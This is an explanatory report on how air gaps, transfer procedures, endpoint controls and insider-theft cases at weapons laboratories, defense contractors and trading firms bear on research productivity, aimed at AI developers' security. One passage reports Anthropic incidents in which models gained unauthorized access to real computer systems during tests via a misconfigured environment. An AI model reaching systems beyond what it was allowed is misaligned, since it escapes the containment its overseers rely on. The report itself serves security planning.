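# Research productivity under strict security at weapons laboratories, defense contractors and trading firms

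## The organizations, their rules and the question for AI developers

Nuclear weapons laboratories, defense contractors and quantitative trading firms employ physicists, engineers and programmers whose work rivals would like to have. To protect it, these organizations restrict which computers their staff use, what those computers can connect to, what anyone may copy and who may know what. These rules slow the work. How much they slow it, and whether they also make the research worse, now matters to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their working habits come from the software industry, where staff take laptops home, use code from the public internet freely and share information widely inside the company. Several writers on AI security want these companies to adopt the rules of the older organizations.

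### Three kinds of organization

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They protect warhead designs, test data and the computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions, chiefly from foreign intelligence services. Weapons staff need a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information, given after a background investigation. A weapons physicist typically works on two networks. The low side, which is less protected, carries email and published papers. The high side, which is more protected, runs the weapons codes and has an air gap, meaning it is not connected to the internet or any other outside network. Files move between the two sides only by cross-domain transfer, a controlled procedure in which a person or software checks each file. The physicist leaves personal phones outside rooms where classified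 work is done, and locks up notes and drives before going home. After a serious lapse, managers may order a stand-down, which stops work until staff finish safety or security checks.

Defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX build aircraft, missiles and satellites. Many of the secrets they hold belong to the government, which writes its security rules into the contract. Foreign intelligence services are again the main worry, and competitors are a lesser one. An engineer's working day depends heavily on the program. Unclassified work resembles work at any large engineering company with a strict IT department. On the most sensitive programs, engineers may leave their phones and laptops in a locker and spend the day in a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a room or building that the US government has accredited for the most sensitive intelligence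 information. Compartmentalization, also called need to know, limits each person to the information their work requires, so two engineers with the same clearance may be unable to discuss their projects with each other. New hires often have to wait for a clearance before they can start the job they were hired to do.

Quantitative trading firms, such as Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, buy and sell securities using their own statistical models. Their secrets are the signals that predict prices and the code that trades on them. The firms usually fear losing these secrets to a competitor, most likely through an employee who leaves to join one. Employees don't need government clearances. Researchers work alongside colleagues, test ideas on years of market data, and learn fairly soon whether an idea makes money. Security controls differ from firm to firm but tend to be concentrated on the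 endpoint, the computer a person works at. Allow-listing restricts that computer to software the firm approved in advance. Egress control limits and monitors what data may leave a computer or network. Both defend against exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of code, data or, at an AI company, model weights.

### RAND's two scales

Model weights are the learned numbers, stored in a large file, that make up a trained AI model. The American nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for protecting them, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system should be able to stop.

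| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates; also insiders, who have less money but real access | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
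| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The definition of SL5, the highest level, is more tentative than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds a second RAND scale, ISL1 to ISL5, because a company can secure its weights and still lose its algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. The scale uses the same five attackers. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation is often enough to pass one on. The insight levels are cumulative, and they add to the weight protections. A company may still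 aim for different levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 and ISL2.

The first two levels are ordinary good practice: multifactor login, encrypted disks, prompt software updates, training, and keeping model weights on servers rather than laptops. Researchers would hardly notice most of these measures.

Level 3 affects daily work. For weights, RAND calls for fewer people with access, software interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person for sensitive operations, and compliance with NIST SP 800-171, the US standard for protecting sensitive unclassified government information on contractors' computers. For insights, ISL3 bans personal devices for AI research and, with rare exceptions, USB drives. Companies limit screenshots, printing and copying from the clipboard, and let research machines open only approved websites. Someone reviews each outside software package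 before it is used in important work, and staff open unfamiliar code from the internet in a separate environment. Companies divide research into formal compartments with codewords and lists of named members, and monitoring software flags employees who start behaving unusually. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these measures are within the range of what security-conscious defense contractors already do.

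At level 4 (SL4) the attackers are states, and some rules apply to staff outside the office. Production systems that run the most sensitive techniques are air-gapped. Secure buildings have no Wi-Fi, and personal phones stay outside certain rooms. Nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. Staff may work remotely only from a few approved fixed locations. They must seek approval for foreign travel, report relationships that could expose them to coercion, accept searches on the way out, and take compulsory vacations so that a stand-in can spot irregularities. Programmers working on sensitive insights cannot use AI coding assistants that send code to an outside vendor. This rule would be a serious burden at most software companies, but a frontier AI developer makes its own assistant and could presumably run it inside the boundary. SL4 also adds protections for model weights, including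 isolated storage, hardware that caps how fast data can flow out, and strict allow-listing of applications.

Level 5 resembles security at a weapons laboratory and is stricter in places. The most protected insights exist only on fully isolated networks in buildings that meet the SCIF standard. Staff may not discuss or work on them anywhere else, and access requires a clearance or something equivalent. Nobody in one of the top compartments belongs to another. Data moves between compartments on physical media, with two people present and a record of each transfer. Employees might have to live on site. For model weights, RAND's SL5 involves protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence material, supervised access for everyone, and eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4.

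These lists record expert judgment, and nobody has run an AI company under the upper levels. The insight scale came from a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up work with 20 specialists, of whom the study lists one as an expert in AI research. Most of the others specialized in security, hardware or espionage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden on research as minimal at ISL1 and ISL2, noticeable at ISL3, and likely to "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate" at the top two levels. They give no percentages, and their experts disagreed about whether the highest levels are worth the burden.

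### The comparison with trading firms

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI laboratories with trading firms in June 2024. A number of people had told him that in an hour's conversation they could give a competitor enough information to wipe out their firm's trading advantage. He argued that trading firms keep their secrets even though these are as easy to pass on as many AI techniques. By his account, thousands of people at the AI laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He guessed that only dozens truly needed the key details of any given breakthrough, few enough for a company to vet and monitor.

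Aschenbrenner thought the practices of secretive hedge funds would leave AI laboratories much better protected against ordinary economic espionage. But he wanted air-gapped data centers, researchers working in SCIFs, intensive vetting and government help to defend against a state that made AI theft its first priority. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, similarly argued that laboratories working toward advanced general AI resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary companies. Arnold would reserve the strictest regime, including clearances and government-audited data centers, for the riskiest models. On RAND's scale, the hedge-fund practices fall around ISL3 and the nuclear-style rules at ISL4 or ISL5. The burdens could differ enormously, so evidence that one set of rules is bearable is weak evidence that the other is.

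The evidence that trading firms keep their secrets is thin. It consists of what unnamed people told one essayist, and a firm whose strategy stops making money may never learn that somebody took it. Trading secrets also differ from those of AI developers. When two firms trade on the same signal, each usually earns less, so a thief has reason to keep quiet about it, whereas a better way to train a model keeps working for everyone who has it. Trading firms can also sue a competitor or a former employee, but lawsuits are not much use against a foreign intelligence service. The comparison does bear on productivity, because these firms do difficult research under tight controls and make a great deal of money. The controls are therefore at least compatible with good work, though nobody outside knows what the firms would have earned without them.

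Aschenbrenner wrote that a security program that slowed one company by 10 percent might hurt it against its competitors, but that the country would be better off with 90 percent of the speed and its secrets intact than with full speed and everything stolen. He chose the 10 percent as an illustration and had not measured it. If it were right, a project planned for twelve months would take a little over thirteen. If the true figure were 50 percent, the project would take two years, and his argument would require a much larger lead over rivals.

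He also argued that gradual tightening would hurt less than a sudden crackdown later. According to RAND, secure buildings, vetting programs and checks on suppliers can take years to set up, however urgent the need, which gives his argument some support.

### Where AI developers stand in late 2026

No public audit places the leading AI developers on either scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues came closest to an outside assessment in July 2026, when they judged that most frontier developers might already be applying the measures at ISL1 and ISL2. They describe the first three levels as steps that companies can likely begin taking now, which suggests that at least some had not finished ISL3. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the top level of the weight scale, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. In 2026 its researchers still treated ISL4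 and ISL5 as levels to plan for years ahead. A reasonable guess is that the large developers have level 2 and parts of level 3 for insights, with stronger protection around the weights.

Arnold cited a less charitable account, an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to insiders. The report described attacks costing under $20,000 that could paralyze a data center. That was well over a year ago, and companies may have fixed a good deal since.

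Anthropic publishes more than most about its safeguards, but it redacts the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The full version goes to the board, an oversight trust and every full-time employee. A weapons laboratory would be unlikely to give its whole staff such a sensitive document, which suggests that a leading AI company is still far from restricting information to those who need it.

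AI developers also have a problem that the older organizations lack, because the thing they are guarding can act. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the security of model weights among its barriers against harmful behavior by its own models, along with sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and reviews of code changes. Such barriers can fail through ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. A strict air gap would prevent this kind of error because it leaves no network connection to misconfigure.

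Developers have begun to give up some speed for security. In November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing down enough to steer AI development safely, and Anthropic, which he runs, put off training its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Amodei may extend it if safety and security progress falls short by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Six weeks is slightly more than a developer would lose in a year under Aschenbrenner's hypothetical 10 percent. But the two are hard to compare directly, because the delay applies to one large training run while smaller research goes on.

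### Three meanings of productivity

People who argue about how much security reduces productivity often mean different things by the word. One meaning is output per person, or how many experiments, designs, papers or lines of working code a researcher produces in a year. Suppose that logins, searches and paperwork take 48 minutes out of each eight-hour day. Output per person would fall by about a tenth, and a team of 100 would need about 11 more people to restore its output. Hiring them is expensive, but a rich organization can pay for it.

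A second meaning is the speed of the whole project, measured in calendar time, which can change independently of the first. A file that waits two days for a cross-domain transfer may take only five minutes of labor, but if ten people need it before they can continue, the project loses two days. Conversely, a training run that fills a computing cluster for three months ends on the same date even if the staff spend part of each morning passing through a security gate. Aschenbrenner's 10 percent referred to this kind of speed. Extra staff help only where labor is the bottleneck, and in AI research the bottleneck is often computing power.

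The third meaning is the quality or originality of the results, which is the hardest to observe. Compartments may stop a researcher from hearing about a colleague's problem that she could have solved in an afternoon. The loss doesn't appear on a timesheet, and the project may finish on schedule with a worse design. An organization can therefore look productive by the first two measures while its ideas get worse, and the damage may take years to show. Trading firms have some protection against this because they can quickly test their ideas in the market. Weapons laboratories have much less, because the United States has not conducted a full nuclear test explosion since 1992.

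## Working on a network cut off from the internet

Programmers use the internet all day to download public code, look up error messages, read manuals and, in the last few years, ask AI assistants to write code. An air gap removes all of this, so it looks like the security rule most likely to slow a technical project.

Organizations that do classified work have mostly responded by keeping the programming off the isolated network where they can. *Mind the development talent gap* (Route Fifty, 2021), an opinion article on government software, gives the usual reasoning that the data is classified but the code typically isn't. A programmer can write a simulation or a mapping tool on an unclassified network, with ordinary tools and possibly without a clearance, and then send it to the classified one, where it runs on the secret data. The article claims that this delivers new capability in six weeks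 instead of six months, but that is an advocate's estimate and should carry little weight.

### Sending code up

The route to a classified machine is easiest to follow at Lawrence Livermore, because Livermore Computing, which runs the laboratory's supercomputers, publishes its user instructions. According to its *Access Prerequisites*, staff at Los Alamos and Sandia can also reach Livermore's classified machines if they have an account and a connection to the secure network. An air-gapped network can therefore connect laboratories in different states.

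Suppose a physicist has changed a simulation program and tested it on the low side. She packs the files into a single archive, because the transfer service doesn't accept folders. She logs in to a transfer server with a one-time password and puts the archive in a directory named TO. Within five minutes the service queues it, then sends it over a one-way link, which can carry data to the classified side but not back. The archive typically arrives in 10 to 15 minutes. She isn't notified when it arrives, so she logs in to the matching server on the high side, looks in a directory named FROM and copies the archive out.

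A Livermore Computing user needs permission before first sending files up to the isolated network. Her group's computer coordinator must sign the form, and she must already have accounts on both networks. The permission does not expire. The scanning is lighter than an outsider might expect, since Livermore Computing tells users that they are responsible for keeping viruses and other hazards out of what they send. Other organizations run automatic checks at this point. Where a person has to look at each delivery, the wait depends on that person's backlog.

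For very large loads, operators copy the files to tape, carry the tape to the other side and read it in, a method that Livermore Computing calls "sneakernet." Files sent this way generally arrive within four hours. (Portable media bring dangers of their own, and in 2004 Los Alamos stopped work partly over removable disks that it believed were missing.)

The service also has small annoyances. It changes hyphens and spaces in file names to underscores, so a script that looks for the original name fails. It also refuses direct connections from outside the laboratory, even over the laboratory's own encrypted link, so a physicist at home has to log in to a machine on site first and send the file from there.

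All of this takes a few minutes of her attention and perhaps 20 minutes of waiting, during which she can do something else. Less obviously, people who face a wait tend to save up their changes and send them together. When a bundle of ten changes fails, it is harder to tell which one caused the trouble.

### Mirrored packages and paired machines

A program copied onto an isolated network probably can't run yet. Most modern programs depend on packages of ready-made code that other people have published, and those packages depend on more packages. On an ordinary computer, one command downloads them all from a public index, but on the isolated network that command fails because it can't reach the index.

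Livermore Computing keeps a store of software packages on the laboratory's unclassified network. When a programmer requests a package that the store lacks, the store fetches it from the public index and keeps a copy. Roughly every weekday morning, the laboratory copies the whole store to the classified network, where programmers can install packages with the usual command. The store handles Python, JavaScript and Java packages, as well as Docker containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. It replaced an older collection of Python packages that took longer to bring new ones to the classified network.

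If the physicist discovers on Tuesday afternoon that she forgot a package, she has to install it on the low side so that the store picks it up, then wait until Wednesday morning, or until Monday if she discovers it on a Friday afternoon. Experienced programmers can avoid most of these delays by building the whole program on the low side first, so that the store collects everything the build requires.

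The mirror is quick partly because it is automatic, and Livermore Computing's description of it mentions no person who approves each package. The package review in RAND's ISL3 would be much slower. If a program depends on 50 packages and a reviewer spends an hour on each, the review would take more than a week of that person's time, while the copying takes one night. An AI company that adopted ISL3 would have to do this review even without an air gap.

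Even with the right packages, a program that works on one kind of computer may fail on another. This is a particular problem with supercomputers because their processors are unusual, so Livermore tends to buy its machines in pairs. El Capitan, its largest classified supercomputer, has a smaller relative of the same design, Tuolumne, for open work. The laboratory did the same with the previous generation, Sierra and Lassen. A physicist can build her program on the open machine, run it on a small invented problem and fix whatever breaks, all with internet access. On the classified machine, she then has to fix only the faults that appear with the real data or at full scale.

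A pair of machines is expensive because the laboratory has to pay for the open one too, but researchers use it for unclassified work between tests.

### Getting an error message out

Suppose the program runs for an hour on the classified machine and then crashes with a page of error messages. On an ordinary network, the physicist would paste them into a search engine or an AI assistant, or send them to whoever wrote the package. But she can't simply copy them off the classified network.

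Moving a file down follows a different procedure from moving one up. A user needs approval from a division leader or department head, must state in advance what kinds of files she will move, and must renew the permission every year. The service takes only text files, and images and movies go through a separate process. Before a file leaves, a derivative classifier, a staff member authorized to judge whether information is classified, reads and approves it. The file then travels by tape, which takes another one to two hours, because Livermore has no fast link in this direction.

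Transfers onto the classified system are handled differently from transfers off it because the risks differ. A harmful file brought in might damage the system or try to steal from it, but would have great difficulty sending anything out. A file taken out may contain a secret, which nobody can recall once it reaches a network connected to the internet.

The reading time depends on the length of the file and how busy the classifier is. If the reading takes an hour, the error messages reach the low side two or three hours after the crash. The physicist finds the fault, corrects the program, sends it up again in 15 minutes or so and starts another run. A fault that needs three rounds takes a working day, while on an ordinary network she might have fixed it in a morning.

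When code crashes on the classified network (the high side), the simplest option is to fix it there, if the editor, compiler and manuals are available. The programmer can also reproduce the crash on the unclassified network (the low side) with made-up data, which works well when the real data did not cause it. Or she can read the error message on one screen and look up its general meaning on another, as long as what she types reveals nothing classified. Retyping a secret from memory would break the rules just as copying the file would, since classification applies to the information and not only to the document. A "file not found" message is usually harmless, but one that includes a dimension from a weapon design is not, and a tired programmer may misjudge the cases in between.

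Most of the waiting comes from taking material off the isolated network, so how much the separation slows a research project depends on how often people need to bring something out. A team that moves a finished program onto the network once a month will barely notice the delay, but a team that learns mainly by looking at odd results and discussing them with outsiders will notice it every day.

### What the Pentagon's software studies measured

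Livermore's figures cover the movement of files, while the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, provides evidence on how long a whole piece of software takes to reach its users. At Congress's request, the Board studied military software in 2018 and 2019, visiting six programs that included a fighter jet, a naval radar and a system for tracking objects in space.

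The Defense Innovation Board's *SWAP Program Visits* (2019), part of its Software Acquisition and Practices study, estimated that software was reaching the field two to ten times more slowly than it could. It blamed outdated requirements, testing rules and a lack of trust in software, but did not mention isolated networks. The nearest complaint is that programs left security certification to the end instead of doing it as they went along. The estimate is only an impression from six visits, and the report lists it under preliminary observations. The visitors may also have left out isolation because they took it for granted in military work.

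Better numbers come from the Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Organization (JIDO), a Pentagon group that worked on countering roadside bombs and similar weapons. JIDO served more than 9,600 users a month on three classified networks. Its programmers worked in an unclassified environment and delivered their code to air-gapped networks. Starting in 2016, JIDO rebuilt the process for moving code between the two. The Defense Innovation Board's *Software Acquisition and Practices (SWAP) Study Vignettes* (2019) include a before-and-after comparison that JIDO made over six months.

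| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying new code on a system that already had its first approval | 23 days | 6 hours |
| From the first new code to deployment | About 170 days | 12 days |
| First security approval of a system | 12 months | 3 months |
| Releases | 11 | 98 |
| Adding a new service | 6 months | 2 hours |

JIDO got these results mainly by approving the process that produced updates, rather than having people review each update by hand. The new system ran nearly all of the required security checks automatically while it built the program, then placed the result on computers that JIDO had already hardened and approved. The official responsible for security watched a live picture of the network's weaknesses instead of reading periodic reports. Once that official trusted the process, individual updates no longer had to wait for a person to review them. JIDO could also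 fix a security hole in its own code on the day it found one, which had sometimes taken months before.

There is no sign that JIDO loosened the air gap. It cut a 23-day wait to less than a day without connecting the classified networks to anything, so most of the old delay must have come from how people ran the approvals. Some may have come from doing the transfers by hand, a delay that isolation causes but good software can remove.

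The comparison has weaknesses. JIDO measured its own project, the study team received the slide from the group's former chief technology officer, and the group changed its tools, teams and procedures at the same time. Two of the slide's percentages are also wrong. The rise from 11 releases to 98 is an increase of 791 percent, not 891, and the drop from 23 days to six hours is about 99 percent, not 92. These errors don't change the picture much, but the slide was prepared to present the project as a success.

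Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, also delivered software faster to a network that stayed cut off from the internet. Its programmers worked in a rented WeWork office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, beside engineers from a small software company, and wrote programs for classified military systems. In under 130 days they had an approved software platform running on the military's secret network at an air base in Qatar. The program that preceded it had to deliver to the same kind of network, and spent $430 million over ten years before the Air Force canceled it. This account comes from Dan Ward, who wrote it for the Defense Innovation Board and openly admired Kessel Run, and it compares only two programs.

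When the F-22 fighter program tried to speed up its software development, its managers listed "Security controls limit flexibility and communication" among three lessons they had learned. But they called culture the biggest hurdle, and according to an earlier assessment, initial upgrades had taken six years because of fixed requirements, huge releases and long test events.

Other delays in the study were much longer than a 15-minute transfer. The space-tracking program had to freeze its software for independent testing and then wait 120 days for the report. The study team waited 17 weeks for permission to write its findings in Google's ordinary document-sharing tools. No air gap was involved, but the request had to get past a series of people who could refuse it. One member of the team had previously set up a similar site, with secure logins, in less than a week.

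Strict security does seem to leave programmers with outdated tools, though approvals cause this more than isolation does. The Defense Innovation Board's *Is Your Compute Environment Holding You Back?* (2019) describes programs where any change to the computers required a complete new security certification. Managers therefore kept the operating system they had at the start, and their programmers could not use new tools as they came out. The guide's first warning sign is that programmers have worse tools than they had in school. Because this problem builds up slowly, a before-and-after comparison over six months would miss it.

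The study's main report, *Software Is Never Done* (2019), also covers nearly four decades of earlier inquiries. A 1987 task force under computer scientist Fred Brooks concluded that the major problems of military software "are not technical problems, but management problems." The 2019 team collected 139 recommendations from previous studies, most of them recent, and found that oversight, contracting and the workforce accounted for 60 percent. Network isolation is not among the recurring themes, but these inquiries mainly examined how the Pentagon buys software, so they were more likely to find fault with that process.

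Since then the Pentagon has tried to make JIDO's approach normal. According to the Department of Defense's *The State of DevSecOps* (2025), by March 2025 it had more than 50 "software factories," teams that use shared tools to build, check and deliver code continuously. (DevSecOps means building security checks into development and operations from the start.) It also had shared services such as Iron Bank, a store of software that military programs can use without vetting it from scratch. The report still described the department's successes as "pockets of excellence" and listed skill gaps, old systems, unsteady funding and cultural resistance among the obstacles. It is the department's own account of its progress and draws largely on interviews with people who run such teams. The JIDO figures are now seven years old, and there is no reason to think the average program has caught up with them.

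### One developer's six years

Official studies rarely describe what it is like to work this way every day. Yonatan Cale, who spent about six years as a developer on an air-gapped network in the Israeli military, has argued in an online discussion that AI companies should probably do their engineering on such a network to protect both their research and their model weights. Cale agreed that the work is annoying, but found it doable and said an organization could do a lot to make it more comfortable. Cale thought an AI company that took the project seriously might build an isolated workplace as good as any in the world.

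Cale's account is one person's testimony and includes no measurements. Someone who stayed for six years probably minded the conditions less than the people who left, and military programmers may tolerate more than an AI researcher with other job offers. Still, the account fits the evidence from Livermore and JIDO that people do write software for years under these conditions, and that the nuisance can vary a lot with how much effort the organization puts into reducing it.

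Another participant in the discussion thought that isolation would soon reduce productivity more, because programmers who can't use AI tools give up more as the tools improve. If an assistant makes a programmer 25 percent more productive, taking it away reduces her output by a fifth. If it doubles her productivity, she loses half, and if it makes her five times as productive, she loses 80 percent. These figures are hypothetical. In 2019 an isolated programmer lost a search engine and some convenience, so evidence from that year, or from Cale's years in the military, may understate how much an air gap would reduce productivity today.

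The same participant acknowledged that AI companies might be an exception, since they have their own assistants, but programmers also use other companies' products. An Anthropic employee could use Cursor, a popular AI code editor, only if Anthropic arranged with its maker to install it on the isolated network. Anthropic would then have to do the same for ten more products, each of which needs computers and people to maintain it, and might eventually stop bothering.

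Cale conceded that productivity would suffer but said companies should start early. If working from home becomes a problem now, for example, a company can allow it for the time being and experiment, perhaps by opening a second secure office near where employees live. In a crisis, the security staff will be too busy to experiment and will simply ban it. This is Aschenbrenner's argument for gradual tightening, made by someone who has worked under the rules. It assumes that companies will use the extra time to solve the problems, and the Pentagon's record gives little reason to expect that.

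### AI models behind the gap

Because model weights are a file, an organization can in principle copy a model onto an isolated network and run it there. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommends doing this for defense and other sensitive work, because a cloud provider can see everything its customers type and Samsung's source code has already leaked through ChatGPT.

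The file for a large AI model is small enough to move onto an isolated network. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte if each parameter uses one byte. Livermore lists a capacity of one terabyte for its one-way link, and its tape service can handle three. Finding the computers to run the model is harder, because the isolated network needs enough specialized chips for everyone who wants to use it and can't borrow capacity from an ordinary commercial cloud at busy times. Developers also replace their models often, so somebody has to bring in and approve each new version, or the isolated staff fall behind.

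CSIS, a Washington research organization, reports in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, one of its supercomputers, to speed up national security research. CSIS does not specify which network Venado was on, but notes that classified weapons systems stay on closed networks while AI and modeling work often runs in less restricted spaces. The presence of a frontier model at a weapons laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a weapons designer can use it on classified data.

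In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote from Los Alamos in November 2025 that there was little ability to use the most powerful models across a broad range of the most consequential defense work. They mostly blamed missing computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement. The air gap contributes to the infrastructure shortage because an isolated network needs its own chips, but a laboratory with enough money could buy them.

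The directors of Livermore and Los Alamos described similar problems at a public event in June 2026, recorded in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026). Kim Budil, who runs Livermore, complained that her laboratory buys very smart machines for classified areas and then removes "all the smart parts" that communicate, so staff may be unable to get the data off them. This is the same problem as with error messages, but on a factory floor or in an experimental hall. Thomas Mason of Los Alamos said that classification and other bureaucratic obstacles made AI especially hard to adopt in weapons work. He expected office software to need little special effort, since companies sell it to everyone, but nobody sells tools for designing nuclear weapons.

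Neither director blamed security alone. Both mentioned the caution of staff whose mistakes could be very serious, and Budil said that the people who run the laboratories' supporting systems were enthusiastic about AI but knew almost nothing about it. The directors were also speaking at an event hosted by a company that sells AI, and they want more money for computing, so they had reasons to stress the difference between what AI can do and what their staff can use. But they didn't say that AI had failed to work on the isolated networks. Los Alamos has built its own AI system for scientific research, URSA, which surveys the literature, proposes designs and runs calculations to test them. The laboratory demonstrated it at the event on the design of an explosive charge.

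By the middle of 2026, models on secure networks had not removed the new disadvantage of isolation for the weapons laboratories. An AI developer could give its isolated researchers its newest model on the day it finished training, which no weapons laboratory can do. That would probably remove the largest part of the disadvantage, provided that the company set aside enough computing power on the isolated network. The company will always be tempted to set aside too few chips, because they could otherwise serve customers or run experiments.

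Some of the productivity loss would remain, because AI agents get much of their usefulness from the internet. Like human programmers, they search for documentation and install packages, and URSA begins by surveying published research. On an air-gapped network, all of this has to come from mirrors. Delays can also waste more of an agent's time than a person's. If a missing package doesn't arrive until morning, a physicist who discovers in the afternoon that she needs it loses a few working hours, while an agent that could have worked overnight loses the whole night. A company could shorten the delay by updating its mirror every hour, as long as no person has to approve each package first.

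## Locked-down workstations and limits on copying code at trading firms

A trading firm can't run its whole business behind an air gap, because its computers have to receive prices and send orders all day. The employees it most fears will steal its code, those about to join a competitor, also need to read that code to do their jobs. Trading firms therefore give staff access to valuable code but try to stop them from taking it, by controlling the computers on which they read it and having them sign contracts that still apply after they quit.

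### How the controls work

In a strict arrangement, a researcher at a trading firm uses a remote desktop to work on a model that predicts share prices. The remote desktop is a window on her computer that shows the screen of another machine in the firm's data center. The code and market data stay on that machine, which sends her only pictures and receives her typing, so the code is still safe if she loses her laptop. The firm can also turn off copying and pasting between the window and the rest of her computer. She could photograph the screen, but photographing a hundred thousand lines would take a very long time, and someone would have to turn the pictures back into working code.

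A researcher at a trading firm typically works on a managed desktop, meaning that the IT department decides what is on it, for example by allow-listing approved programs. The USB ports may work with a keyboard but not a memory stick. A web filter blocks file-storage and code-sharing sites, and perhaps personal email.

No filter can list every risky site, so a firm may also monitor outgoing traffic. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the firm routes each connection through its own server, which decrypts the traffic for inspection and re-encrypts it before passing it on. Software can then look for large uploads, unfamiliar destinations or text that matches the firm's code. The repositories, where programmers keep code and its history, also record who opened which files. These records don't prevent access, but they let a security team notice when someone reads code unrelated to their job.

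These controls take some of a researcher's time. A remote desktop adds a short delay to each keystroke, which she won't notice if the data center is nearby but may if it is on another continent. When she needs a new tool, she files a request and waits. She can't paste faulty code into an outside AI assistant, and if a large but harmless upload sets off an alarm, she has to explain it.

A trading researcher still has a much easier time than the physicist at Livermore. She can search the web, and when her program crashes, she sees the error message at once and can look it up. The strictest rules apply to taking code out of the firm, which she rarely needs to do. An AI researcher who works with outside partners or contributes to public software would run into those rules more often.

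### What the theft cases document

Trading firms publish little about their security, so much of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits and prosecutions. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A firm that goes to court therefore has to describe some of its measures and has a reason to make them sound thorough.

The best-known case concerns Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs who worked on its high-frequency trading system, which buys and sells within fractions of a second. In *United States of America v. Sergey Aleynikov*, Judge Cote (2010) summarized the measures that prosecutors said the bank had taken. Employees signed a confidentiality agreement and gave Goldman the rights to ideas they developed there, and only staff with a reason to see the system's source code could open it. Aleynikov was one of them, and on his last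 day, in June 2009, he sent hundreds of thousands of lines of the code to an outside server in Germany.

Goldman did not block the transfer but noticed it later while monitoring uploads, according to *FBI Arrests Russian over Goldman Sachs trade secret theft*, a Risk.net report. The bank recovered the command history Aleynikov had deleted and found that he had moved 32 megabytes of code on at least three occasions. The FBI arrested him four weeks after he left Goldman. A fraud-prevention executive quoted in the report had assumed that Goldman had elaborate controls, and thought that such code "should not be allowed to leave the building." Aleynikov said he had meant to copy only open-source files and had passed nothing on. The law firm Willkie (2018) wrote that he also put code in a repository used by Teza Technologies, his new employer.

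The transfer was 32 megabytes, about the size of eight or ten phone photographs, and people send that much every day for ordinary reasons. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about one terabyte, some 30,000 times more. An alarm based on size should therefore work far better for an AI company's model weights than for the code that contains its algorithmic insights.

In 2011, the financial technology site Finextra reported that the hedge fund Citadel had obtained a restraining order against Yihao Ben Pu, an engineer on its trading models. Citadel said he had installed unauthorized programs to bypass its security measures and then moved confidential files to external devices. This implies that the firm's computers normally made such copying difficult, though the article doesn't describe how. It also suggests that any allow-listing the firm had was incomplete, since unapproved programs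 ran. Pu said Citadel had overreacted. Federal prosecutors charged him two months after Citadel sued, and he pleaded not guilty.

Two Sigma, another hedge fund, kept records of what its staff read. A July 2014 story in Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, describes the firm's allegations against Kang Gao, an analyst. By mid-2013 Two Sigma had learned that he was looking at code unrelated to his own models. When the firm confronted him, he said he was curious. According to the firm, he went on viewing forbidden material from his home computer and repeatedly emailed confidential research to a private account. He resigned in February 2014, and police arrested him six days later at his exit interview. He pleaded not guilty and was still in jail in July, unable to post bail.

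Two Sigma found out from its logs what Gao was reading long before he resigned, but it seems to have left his access largely unchanged after the first warning. The firm also let at least some staff reach its code from home computers, which RAND's ISL3 would forbid.

Susquehanna, an options trading firm, seems to have stopped a code theft mainly by firing an engineer quickly. Markets Media's *Ex-Susquehanna Engineer Arrested For Trading Code Theft* (2017) summarizes the criminal complaint against Dmitry Sazonov, a software engineer who had worked there for 13 years. According to the complaint, in February 2017 he feared for his job after his supervisor resigned, and he gathered code for the firm's new trading platform on his work computer, disguised it and prepared emails to a personal account. Susquehanna fired him and escorted him out before he could send them. His computer stayed at the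 firm, and he kept asking for his personal files. When he came to collect them in April, an FBI agent posing as an employee handed him a disk and arrested him.

This was partly luck, if the account is complete, since nothing in it suggests that the firm knew about the emails when it fired him. But it is also a good argument for cutting off access at the moment of dismissal, which takes no time from the remaining staff.

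Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* (2013) describes how Samarth Agrawal, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, copied and printed thousands of pages of code and took the printouts with him. Blocked USB ports and web filters don't prevent printing, so RAND's ISL3 limits printing as well as copying.

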